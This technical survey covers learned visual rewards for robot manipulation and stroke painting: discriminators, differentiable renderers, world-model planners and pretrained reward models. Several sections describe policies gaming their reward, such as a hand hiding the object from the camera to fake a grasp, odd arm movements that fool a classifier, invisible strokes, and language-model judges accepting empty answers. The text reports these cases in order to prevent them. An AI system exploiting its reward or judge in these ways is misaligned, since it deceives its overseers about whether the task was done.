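The discriminator gave a lower position error than DeepMimic on nine of the 15 motions and a higher one on five, though several of the differences are tiny. It matched joint speeds better on 13, which means smoother movement. DeepMimic's averages for the cartwheel and backflip are poor because about half of those training runs got stuck. Zhang and colleagues also switched off a rule that normally ends an attempt when the pose strays too far from the recording, and DeepMimic might have done better with it.

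Training on the learned reward produced its own failures, in which the humanoid got stuck on the wrong motion. It stayed standing instead of doing a sideflip, and it lay down and got up again instead of rolling. It ran badly because the policy tracked the body's overall position poorly. Only three of the discriminator's many inputs describe that position, and the researchers suspect that the gradient penalty stops the discriminator from giving them enough weight.

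This method needs measured positions, so it can't be used directly when a photograph is the only description of the goal. If the list instead held the pixel differences between the camera image and the goal image, the old problem would return. The list would be all zeros only if the camera image matched the photograph exactly, and a change in the light would count as an error even with the mug on its coaster.

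## Passing the discriminator's gradient back to the actions

With a *differentiable renderer*, software can calculate which actions would raise the discriminator's score, so the policy doesn't have to find them by trial and error. The renderer is a program or network that turns actions into an image and lets the software compute how each pixel would change if an action changed slightly. For robots, the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) names two sources of such gradients: differentiable simulators and *world models* (networks trained to predict how a scene responds to an action).

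### From the score to the action

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $a$ the action it chooses, $x$ the image that results and $f(x)$ the discriminator's score. The chain rule gives the effect of the parameters on the score:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\;\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\;\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\partial f/\partial x$ describes how the score responds to each pixel, $\partial x/\partial a$ how each pixel responds to each action, and $\partial a/\partial\theta$ how the action responds to the parameters. For the summed squared pixel error $S = \sum_i (x_i - g_i)^2$, which training has to lower, the matching expression is

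$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta} = -2\,(x-g)^{\top}\;\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\;\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

The action gradients from pixel error and from a discriminator differ only in the pixel term. Pixel error moves every pixel towards its value in the goal image, while a discriminator's gradient can be zero for some pixels. Both methods multiply the pixel term by the same $\partial x/\partial a$, so actions that change the image strongly get a larger gradient.

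Suppose an image has two pixels, where pixel 1 shows background light and pixel 2 shows the object. The current image is (0.5, 0.2) and the goal image is (0.1, 0.6). Action 1 moves the object and raises pixel 2 by 0.1 per unit. Action 2 casts a shadow and lowers pixel 1 by 0.5 per unit. The table shows how much one training step with a step size of 1 changes each action.

| Training signal | Direction of push on the pixels | Action 1 (object) | Action 2 (shadow) |
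|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | (−0.8, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Discriminator that ignores the background | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Discriminator that favours darkness | (−1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Discriminator that slightly favours darkness | (−0.2, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both pixels are equally far from the goal, but pixel error pushes the shadow five times as hard because the shadow changes its pixel five times as much. The first step lowers the error from 0.32 to 0.19, and 95% of that reduction comes from the shadow. If training continues, the shadow covers half of its remaining distance at every step, while the object needs about 35 steps to get halfway.

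A discriminator that has learned to favour darkness, perhaps because its goal images came from a dim room, also rewards the shadow, as pixel error does. A preference for darkness one-fifth as strong as its preference for the object is enough to push both actions equally. The discriminator can also do more harm than pixel error, which stops rewarding the shadow once pixel 1 reaches 0.1, because if its gradient stays the same, it rewards darkness until the pixel is black.

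The chain rule also explains the plateau. When a mug that doesn't overlap its target moves slightly, pixel error rises at its front edge by as much as it falls at its back edge, so the total doesn't change. A discriminator can avoid this if its gradient differs between the two edges. But no discriminator can help before the gripper touches the mug, because a small change in the gripper's path doesn't move the mug, so $\partial x/\partial a$ gives no information about it. Painting is much easier because a brush stroke marks the canvas immediately.

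### Painting with a neural renderer

Huang, Heng and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked on reproducing a picture with brush strokes, a task SPIRAL had learned by trial and error. They first trained a network to draw single strokes, using random examples from a graphics program. The network's input is 13 numbers, which set the stroke's three control points, its colour, and its thickness and transparency at each end.

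The Wasserstein discriminator, like SPIRAL's, compares the painting with its target. The policy outputs five strokes at a time, and its reward is the resulting change in the discriminator's score, as in SPIRAL++. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward from a given canvas. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the reward for the next canvas and the critic's estimate for that canvas. Both depend on the strokes through the renderer, so the gradient reaches the stroke parameters directly. A painting of 200 strokes takes 40 steps, but the gradient only has to pass through one of them, because the critic estimates the reward from the rest.

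Huang and colleagues measured the benefit of this gradient by training the same kind of policy without it, so the critic had to learn how strokes change the canvas. On photographs of celebrities, the policy with the gradient ended with one-twentieth of the pixel distance of the policy without it. An improved version without the gradient, which evaluated the image in patches, still had five times the pixel distance of the policy with the gradient.

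Huang and colleagues also tried pixel distance as the reward in place of the discriminator. The policy trained on the discriminator's score ended with a lower pixel distance on test photographs, as in SPIRAL, and its paintings had richer textures. Both rewards used the same renderer, so the discriminator's advantage isn't limited to trial-and-error learning. They conclude that the Wasserstein score measures differences between paintings and photographs better than pixel distance. But, as with SPIRAL, the numerical test was pixel distance, so it shows only that the score is easier to optimise.

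The advantage looks smaller in a later experiment. In *Content Masked Loss*, Schaldenbrand and Oh (2021) adapted the system for a robot arm. Some of the original strokes were more than half as wide as the canvas, so they fixed the width at 5% of the canvas, limited the length and made the paint opaque. They compared finished paintings with photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of an image network. Paintings made with the discriminator reward scored 240 and those made with squared pixel error scored 241, where lower is better. Both scores are unusually high because paintings look so unlike photographs, so FID may miss real differences. Still, Schaldenbrand and Oh found that none of the five rewards they tested produced clearly better finished paintings than the rest.

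With 20 opaque strokes, Huang and colleagues' policy reached a third of SPIRAL's pixel distance. They point out that SPIRAL also differed in receiving its reward only at the end and choosing its stroke parameters one after another, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gradient alone.

In *Neural Painters*, Nakano (2019) removed reinforcement learning altogether. He trained a network to imitate MyPaint, the painting program that SPIRAL used. The policy outputs a full set of strokes, the network paints them, and the discriminator's gradient passes back through every stroke. Nakano then gives the same strokes to MyPaint.

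SPIRAL needed several computers with multiple processors for a few days. Nakano's experiments ran on a single graphics processor in Google Colaboratory, an online programming service. He attributes part of the reduction in computing to giving each stroke its own gradient, whereas SPIRAL had only one final reward. Unlike SPIRAL's policy, Nakano's also didn't hide its early strokes under later ones. He compared the paintings only by eye, so the evidence that his method needs less computing is stronger than the evidence that its paintings are as good.

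### When the renderer is wrong

The gradient comes from the learned renderer, not the real painting program, and the policy can learn to exploit differences between the two. MyPaint has ten brush sizes, but Nakano's network also accepts sizes in between. His policy came to rely on those sizes, and the painting changed when MyPaint rounded them. The setting that lifts the brush off the canvas is either on or off in MyPaint, but the network drew strokes that flickered in and out when given values in between. The policy soon produced only invisible strokes. Small changes left them invisible, so the gradient was zero and training stopped making progress. Nakano left this setting out.

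In *Inverse Graphics GAN*, Lunz, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network to generate 3D shapes, with a discriminator comparing pictures of the shapes with training images. Each shape is a grid of cells with values from 0 to 1, but the standard graphics program accepts only empty or filled cells, so the software fills every cell whose value is above a random threshold. To get a gradient, they trained a second renderer, a neural network, to copy the program's pictures of the resulting grids.

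This leaves the neural renderer free to draw anything for values between 0 and 1. The generator can then find grids that look convincing in the neural renderer's pictures but wrong in the real program's. The remedy is an extra loss for the renderer:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log D(R(b)) - \log D(\tilde{R}(c))\right)^2\right]$$

Here $c$ is the original grid, $b$ is its binary version, $R$ is the real program and $\tilde R$ is the neural renderer. The loss trains the renderer to produce pictures that, on average, get the same discriminator score as the real program's pictures.

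The same idea would work for a gripper that can only open or close. Suppose the policy outputs 0.7, so a random threshold closes the gripper 70% of the time. If the real image scores −0.2 with the gripper closed and −3 with it open, the average score is 0.7 × −0.2 + 0.3 × −3 = −1.04. The loss trains the renderer to draw an image for 0.7 that also scores −1.04. Training on other values in the same way gives the score a constant slope of 2.8 towards closing the gripper, whereas Nakano's renderer gave no slope towards lifting the brush.

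With this loss, the FID fell from 86.4 to 20.7 for chairs and from 180.1 to 35.8 for couches. The renderer also had to keep learning from the generator's current shapes. When Lunz and colleagues first trained it on random cubes, the FID for chairs was 20.4 if they kept training it and 141.9 if they then froze it.

Each comparison needs a picture from the real renderer. This is easy to get from a graphics program, but a robot would have to carry out the action and photograph the result. The loss also does not correct the discriminator's mistakes. If real images score higher when they are dark, the neural renderer learns to reproduce that bias.

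### Small changes that raise the score

Even with a correct renderer, the score can rise without progress on the task. For example, a Wasserstein discriminator whose slope is at most 1 might score greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 would be almost invisible, but it moves the image a distance of 0.01 × 128 = 1.28, so the score can rise by up to 1.28. Moving the mug in the earlier example changes 4% of the pixels by 60 of 255 grey levels, a distance of about 6.0. In the worst case, faint noise could therefore raise the score by about a fifth of the most that moving the mug could.

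A policy that controls a gripper or a brush usually can't add such noise to a real image. The risk is greater in a world model, where a planner may adjust the predicted states as well as the actions. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner of this kind, which searches for actions that lead from the current image to a goal image and measures success by distance in the model's learned representation.

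The planner adjusts the states because the ordinary method, which runs the model from start to finish and passes the gradient back through every step, is unstable. Over 50 steps, a gradient multiplied by 1.1 at each step grows 117-fold, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to 0.5% of its original size. Treating the states between start and goal as separate unknowns avoids passing the gradient through so many steps, and a penalty keeps each state close to what the model predicts from the one before.

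But the planner could then find a tiny change to the numbers describing a state, even one far from the goal, that makes the model predict that doing nothing would reach the goal in one step. Psenka and colleagues therefore block the gradient with respect to the model's input states and keep the one with respect to the actions. They also reward closeness to the goal at every step, add random noise to the states, and occasionally run the full chain to correct the plan. Their planner achieved success rates up to 10% higher than those of existing planners in less than half the computing time.

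Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the same kind of error when the planner adjusts only the actions. They subtracted the predicted distance to the goal from the actual distance after running the actions in a simulator. As gradient planning continued on a maze task, the predicted distance fell but the actual distance didn't. The cross-entropy method, which tries many random action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones near them, had almost no such gap.

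Adding the planner's own trajectories to the model's training data did not close the gap, but *adversarial training* worked. This method alters the recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict correctly despite the changes. It made the planning loss smoother. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | Gradient planning, adversarial training | Cross-entropy method |
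|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Navigate a maze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Get past a wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reach with a jointed arm | 42% | 76% | 66% |

Gradient planning also took only a tenth of the time. Like Psenka and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues used distance between image features as the goal, not a discriminator. The results therefore concern the world model's errors, and a discriminator would add its own. Agrawal and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot.

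### Repairing the image distance instead

If pixel error gives a poor gradient, a better distance might make the discriminator unnecessary. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Neural Painting*, use *optimal transport*, which treats brightness as material and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into the other. After scaling the brightness of each image to sum to 1, the cost is

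$$W(x,g) = \min_{P}\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. Moving a mug twice as far costs about twice as much, so the cost has a slope towards the target even when the two positions don't overlap.

Zou and colleagues adjust the stroke parameters by gradient descent through a neural renderer, without training a policy. They calculate a smoothed version of the transport cost on a 48 by 48 image to save time, multiply it by 0.1, and add it to the absolute pixel error. In their examples, strokes that got stuck when they used only pixel error reached their targets when they added the transport cost, and paintings of a flower and handwritten digits recovered more detail. They compared these results only by eye.

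The transport cost removes the plateau but doesn't distinguish the object from the background. In the two-pixel example, the scaled image is (0.71, 0.29) and the scaled goal is (0.14, 0.86), so 0.57 of the brightness has to move by one pixel. Descent on this cost pushes action 1 by 0.10 and action 2 by 0.20, so the shadow still gets the larger push, but the ratio is two to one instead of five to one.

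Schaldenbrand and Oh instead began by rewarding the policy for matching the target's image features, which they extracted with VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The policy produced only blank canvases, whatever settings they tried. A canvas with a few strokes looks so unlike a photograph that its features appeared random, and even a close copy of the target had features very different from the target's.

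Their second version applies VGG-16 only to the target photograph. The result is a mask $m$ that gives each pixel a weight from 0 to 1, with higher weights for areas such as the eyes and mouth. The loss for pixel $i$ is

$$\min\left(|x_i - g_i|,\,\lambda\right)\,m_i$$

The cap $\lambda$ limits how much any one pixel can contribute. Without it, a white canvas biases the policy towards dark paint, because painting black where the target is dark removes the largest errors. In a test with 332 people, this reward produced the most face-like paintings between 30 and 200 strokes, ahead of the discriminator and plain pixel error. The subject became recognisable earlier, but final quality was about the same.

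A mask could remove the shadow from the two-pixel example by giving the background a weight of zero. For the mug, however, if a mask made from the goal image counted only the mug's final position, the loss would stay flat until the mug reached it. Transport and masking could complement each other, and neither needs a set of goal images. But they require the designer to decide in advance what matters, which a discriminator can learn from suitable examples.

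### World models for robots

Some recent robot systems use a learned visual reward or pass gradients through a world model, but not both. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a policy that samples eight action sequences from one real observation. A world model predicts the resulting camera images, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better sequences more likely. The gradient doesn't pass through the world model, so the policy still learns by trial and error, though the world model simulates the attempts. *SuperMimic* (2026) passes the gradient through a learned world model to train a humanoid robot's policy, but its reward comes from the simulator, not from judging images.

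The quality of the visual reward matters in either case. *DiWA* (2025) reports that training robot policies inside a world model, with a learned classifier as the reward, improved three real manipulation skills without further practice on the robot. In simulation, the policies improved more when the world model also learned from exact object positions and the reward was more accurate.

The images that the discriminator scores must also show what the actions would cause. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) studied a model that generates both a video of the task and the actions to carry it out. During training, the share of imagined videos that showed the task completed rose from 18% to 50%. When a world model predicted the outcome of the same actions, the share of predictions that showed the task completed stayed between 6% and 13%. A discriminator that scored the imagined videos would have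 rewarded progress that the actions didn't produce.

### Painting with real brushes

Robot painters must account for differences between simulated and real strokes. For *FRIDA*, Schaldenbrand, McCann and Oh (2022) built a differentiable simulation of painting that matches reality more closely than earlier ones. The robot plans its strokes in the simulation but regularly replans after looking at the real canvas, so it can respond to strokes that turned out differently than planned.

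In *IMPASTO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm make random strokes in oil paint and trained a network to predict the canvas after each stroke. The network takes as input the current canvas and the stroke's position, length, bend, angle and force. To copy a painting, the robot plans five strokes, paints two, photographs the canvas and plans again. The network is differentiable, but the planner samples many possible strokes instead of following the gradient. Wang and colleagues note that gradient methods tend to get stuck in local minima.

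They measured the error of each stroke as the network predicted it and as the robot painted it. Averaged over single strokes by five artists, the weighted pixel error was 0.022 in the prediction and 0.049 on the canvas. Some of the difference may come from lighting and canvas colour, which also affect the photographs. In two paintings of 17 and 18 strokes, the error on the canvas was only 7 to 9% higher than predicted. Replanning may have helped, but the predictions were also less accurate to begin with.

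Colour causes another mismatch, because the planner in *CoBrush* (2026) can choose any colour but the robot has only a small set of acrylic paints. The software assigns each stroke to the nearest paint, so a gradient that shifts a stroke's colour changes the real painting only if the shift is large enough to select a different paint.

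## Using a ready-made reward model instead of training a discriminator

A discriminator like HIL-SERL's takes about 1,200 labelled images to train and learns only one task. In 2026 a practitioner can avoid this work by photographing the goal and measuring the distance to it in an existing representation trained on videos. They can also use a *general-purpose reward model*, a large pretrained model that scores a robot video against a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the coaster", without training on that task.

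### Distances learned from time

Ordinary image features give the robot's arm too much weight, as the tests in simulated scenes showed. HOLD and VIP instead use representations learned from the time between video frames. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, describe the usual recipe. Each frame of a successful video gets a value equal to minus the number of frames left until the end. An encoder network $\phi$ learns to place frames so that the distance between a frame and the goal reflects that number. The reward for a camera image $x$ with goal image $g$ is then

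$$r(x) = -\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

The labels require no manual annotation because they come from each video's frame count. They should also help with the plateau. A hand reaching for the mug is closer in time to the finished task than a hand at rest, so the reward can rise before the mug moves.

However, the frame count also includes any time the person wasted. Suppose someone needs 100 frames to move a mug to a coaster, but stops after frame 40 to talk to a visitor for 60 frames. Frame 20 is then labelled as 140 frames from the goal instead of 80. The picture hardly changes during the pause, but its label falls from 120 to 60. Verghese and Atkeson add that such video collections mostly contain successes, so a failed attempt that looks like a demonstration may get a high reward. The encoder also has to transfer from videos of people to videos of robots.

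Verghese and Atkeson's own method predicts how points on the object will move between one frame and the next, and rewards the robot when the points move in the predicted direction. A pause therefore distorts only the rewards given during the pause. Starting from ten robot demonstrations, the method raised a real robot's success rate by over 30% with an hour of practice. They compared it with VIP and report that their policies matched or outperformed prior work. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't measure how much of the gain came from avoiding the effect of pauses.

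### RoboReward: one score per attempt

General-purpose reward models usually start from a vision-language model, a network that is pretrained on images and text and can answer questions about a video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two of these models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score a complete attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose five levels after simulated tests in which policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no reward.

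Most public robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures from them by changing only the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short without changing the instruction. Another general model, GPT-5 mini, checked the resulting scores. Together with real failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot policy tests scored by people, this gave 45,072 training examples.

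Without the invented failures, the smaller model's average error on the test set rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels. The error barely changed on the RoboArena part of the test, which resembled the real failures in training.

The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples that a person checked. The table gives the average error, in levels, for some of the 22 models tested.

| Model | Average error (lower is better) |
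|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B was made | 0.89 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because it also helped write and filter the examples before the person saw them. All the general models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The averages also hide large differences between robots. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

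Lee and colleagues then used the scores to improve an existing policy on a real arm, giving a reward only at the end of each attempt. They measured success over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

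The order matches the benchmark. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Gemini mistakenly gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey held above the towel. In the mug task, the same mistake would reward a robot for holding the mug over the coaster without putting it down.

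### Robometer: a score for every frame

A single score at the end of an attempt doesn't show which of the policy's actions helped. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates, for every frame, progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better.

For a successful video, the training target for progress rises evenly from beginning to end. A failed attempt has no obvious target. If the robot carries the mug halfway and drops it, nobody can say exactly how much progress each frame shows, but the attempt is clearly worse than one that ends on the coaster. Liang and colleagues therefore train on most failures only through comparisons. Their dataset has over a million examples from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people.

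To create more comparisons, they pair a video of the requested task with a video of a different task, whose progress target is 0 throughout. They also play part of a successful video backwards, so that the mug seems to slide away from the coaster, and lower the progress target to match.

The effect of the comparisons can be seen on videos from scenes the model had not trained on. A common test of these models checks whether predicted progress rises with time in successful videos, but a model that only counted frames would pass it perfectly. Liang and colleagues also measured how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On this measure, 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is a reversed ranking.

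| What Robometer trained on | Correlation of progress with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful videos only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation with time hardly changes, but the ranking score doubles. If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.64 means 82% of the pairs are in the right order. RoboReward's two versions scored 0.50 and 0.47. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, it scored 0.55, so both the method and the larger collection of data contributed to its higher score. On RoboRewardBench, that version had an error of 0.75, lower than RoboReward 4B's but higher than RoboReward 8B's.

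Liang and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with each reward, starting from the same pretrained policy. Each result is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | With RoboReward 4B | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Training on the bowl took about 40 minutes. The reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded and should end, and Liang and colleagues blame this for much of RoboReward's poor result. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The attempt then ended early with a full reward, which taught the policy to pick up the wrong object again. RoboReward had been trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, so such training doesn't reliably prevent this scoring error.

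The comparison favours Robometer in one respect, because Liang and colleagues also used RoboReward's scores to guide the policy during an attempt. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score a whole attempt once, and used it that way on their own robot. Liang and colleagues chose the 4B version because it did slightly better than the 8B in their own ranking test, although it does worse on RoboRewardBench.

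### When progress is the wrong question

A progress score can stay high after a mistake. If the arm pushes the mug past the coaster, the picture may still look like one from near the end of a successful attempt. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores the latest movement instead of the current picture. Its model learns only from successful demonstrations, without progress labels. It uses the instruction and recent frames to predict how the image features would change over the next few steps if the attempt were going well. The software then compares this prediction with the actual change.

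Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Let $m$ be the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger one. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1 - m)$$

If the features followed the mug's position exactly, the rewards would be as follows.

| What the mug does | $a$ | $m$ | Reward |
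|---|---|---|---|
| Moves as predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves the right way, half as far or twice as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Moves sideways by the predicted distance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Moves away by the predicted distance | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A robot that pushes the mug forwards and then back earns no net reward, as long as the predicted direction stays the same. Zhang and colleagues report that this reward separated successes from failures better than progress scores did, reduced reward exploitation and produced better policies, including on four real tabletop tasks. But if the arm dominates the image features here too, the robot could earn much of the reward by moving its arm correctly, even if it misses the mug.

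### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, show that a general model used without preparation can reward failed attempts. In a simulator, a robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The model often scored attempts as successful as soon as the arm picked up the nut. The policy learned to collect this reward, and its score rose during training, but it never completed the task.

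Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The software cuts each demonstration off at every frame, so five demonstrations of 100 frames give 500 clips, most of them showing an unfinished task. A second model receives the current instruction and examples of the mistakes it causes, and proposes a new wording. The software keeps the new wording if it improves this objective:

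$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

Successes have so little weight in the score that a few false positives can outweigh them. An instruction that makes the model accept every finished clip but also 2% of the unfinished ones scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. An instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, so the search ranks it higher, although it would never give the policy any reward. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers from such an instruction. They therefore repeat the search from different starting points, using different models to generate the wording, and keep the best result.

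They report that the improved instructions led to better policies than other ways of using a general model with few or no examples, and that the method also worked on a real robot putting a lid on a pot. The instructions are rewritten before the policy starts training, so this adds no computation during training. However, all the unfinished clips come from attempts that were about to succeed. They include the mug on its way to the coaster but not the mug stuck on the rim, so an instruction can score perfectly and still lead the model to count the stuck mug as a success.

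### Choosing between the options

| | Small discriminator | Distance in a pretrained representation | General-purpose reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for a new task | About 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure | One goal image | None, or 3 to 10 demonstrations to improve the instruction |
| Computation | A small network, once per frame | An encoder, once per frame | Billions of parameters, once per attempt or once per frame |
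| Fine placement | Good, if the failures include near misses | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| New cameras and scenes | Usually needs new images | Needs a new goal image, and may still fail | Good on average, but uneven |
| Correction during training | Add the mistakes and retrain | Requires retraining the encoder | Possible, but slower |

Only some of these differences were measured directly. Lee and colleagues compared RoboReward with human rewards on the same robot, and Liang and colleagues compared RoboReward with Robometer. Neither group's robot experiments included a small discriminator trained for the task, so the comparison of the first and last columns is based on separate experiments and on how the models work.

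The difference in computation comes from how many times each model runs. For a 240-frame attempt, RoboReward runs once, while Robometer runs 240 times if it scores every frame, each time on up to eight frames. Liang and colleagues add the rewards to the stored attempts in the background so that the robot doesn't have to wait.

For fine placement, only the small discriminator has good evidence behind it, from the insertion and assembly tasks in HIL-SERL and PAKT. On RoboReward's scale, a perfect attempt gets a 5, and an attempt that misses one minor requirement, such as a small placement tolerance, gets a 4. The model's average error is 0.67, so it can't reliably tell the two apart.

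Image resolution is another obstacle. Robometer's training images are 240 pixels along their shorter side, so a typical frame is about 320 pixels wide. If the camera's view is 60 cm across, each pixel covers almost 2 mm, and a memory module 1 mm short of fully seated is only about half a pixel from its final position. A discriminator that receives a 10 cm wide crop at 128 pixels across has more than twice as many pixels per millimeter. A user could crop the video for Robometer too, but the close-up would look less like the videos Robometer was trained on.

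The general models have better evidence that they work with new cameras and scenes. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on six robot set-ups that were not in its training data, filmed from various angles. Its ranking score ranged from 0.48 on a pair of small arms to 0.87 on a single arm. An average from other laboratories is therefore a poor predictor of how well the model will work on a particular robot, so it is worth testing the model on a few dozen of that robot's successes and failures before relying on it.

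Further training can also correct a general model. Training Robometer on 11,000 videos of robot failures and corrections raised its ranking score from 0.44 to 0.79 and required only one graphics processor. But this was done before any policy training and used far more data than a practitioner is likely to have. With a small discriminator, when the policy reaches a state that the network wrongly scores as a success, a person can add a few images of that state to the negatives and retrain the network straight away.

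For a mug and a fixed coaster, a small discriminator is the safer choice, since collecting its images takes about five minutes. A robot that has to do many loosely defined tasks in different rooms would benefit more from a general model. Verghese and Atkeson suggest combining a reward for every step with a model like RoboReward that scores the outcome. For a precise task, Robometer's reward could instead guide the arm towards the coaster while a small discriminator checks whether the mug is on it, though this is only a proposal so far.

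## How a policy exploits the discriminator, and how training can prevent it

A small discriminator can do well on held-out images and still fail once a policy trains on its score, because the policy can reach situations unlike any in those images. If the score is too high in those situations, reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to them more likely.

In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier trained on a fixed set of successes and failures. The policy learned to move the arm in a peculiar way that raised the classifier's estimate of success to 1.0, although the object never reached the marker. The failures in the training set included no such movement.

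A classifier's false positives can be too rare to stand out in a test. Suppose it wrongly accepts one failure image in 1,000. A test on 1,000 held-out failures would find about one mistake, which looks excellent. But a training run with 25,000 failure images would contain about 25 false positives, and the policy earns a reward for each. If one of them shows a pose that the arm can hold, the policy can learn to hold it for a whole attempt. The same classifier would then be wrong about almost 100% of the images it judges, up from 0.1%.

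Some classifier errors do no harm because the policy never encounters them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic rewards for training language models, points out that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach whatever triggers it. In one experiment covered by the review, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the answers that the judge wrongly accepted were empty, which are very easy to produce. In the mug task, wrongly accepting a mug balanced on its handle is fairly safe because the arm will hardly ever balance one, but if the classifier wrongly accepts a raised elbow, the policy will exploit that error within minutes.

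### The gripper in front of the camera

A well-known case of this kind had a human judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it as one of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour. A robot hand had to grasp an object. A person occasionally watched two video clips and chose the one closer to the goal, and the software inferred a reward from these choices. All the clips showed the scene from one viewpoint, and the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

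A discriminator that receives the same view could make the same mistake, and extra negatives would not correct it. With the green object, images of the strange arm movement differ from those of success, so a classifier can learn to reject them. But when the hand hides the object, a failed grasp and a real one can look almost identical, and training the discriminator to reject failed grasps would also lower its score for real ones. The discriminator needs more information, such as input from a second camera or a depth sensor. For the mug, a single camera above the table may not show whether the mug is standing on the coaster or is a centimetre above it.

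### False positives do more damage than false negatives

Lin and colleagues tested whether false positives or false negatives in the reward harm learning more. They trained an arm to reach a point in space. Starting from a correct reward, they randomly flipped a share of the negative rewards to positive in some runs and a share of the positive rewards to negative in others. The policy still learned the task with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

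A false positive rewards the policy for reaching a state that doesn't complete the task, which encourages it to return there. A false negative only withholds the reward for a successful state. If the discriminator still rewards other successful states, the policy can learn from those, though perhaps more slowly.

A likely reason that false positives harm training more than false negatives is that they can affect many more steps. Early in training almost every step is a failure, so if 20% of failures are rewarded by mistake, a 50-step attempt collects about ten false rewards, and one real success is hard to notice among them. False negatives can affect only the few steps that succeed. The average rewards alone don't explain the difference, because equal rates of either error narrow the gap between success and failure by the same amount. If the correct reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure,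 rewarding 20% of failures by mistake gives averages of 1 and 0.2, and missing 20% of successes gives averages of 0.8 and 0, so the gap is 0.8 in both cases.

A real discriminator's false positives are probably worse than these random ones. When the software flips rewards at random, all failed states have the same average reward, so the policy gains nothing by returning to a particular one. A discriminator that mistakes a failed state for success makes the same mistake each time the robot returns to it, so the policy gets as much reward there as it would for succeeding.

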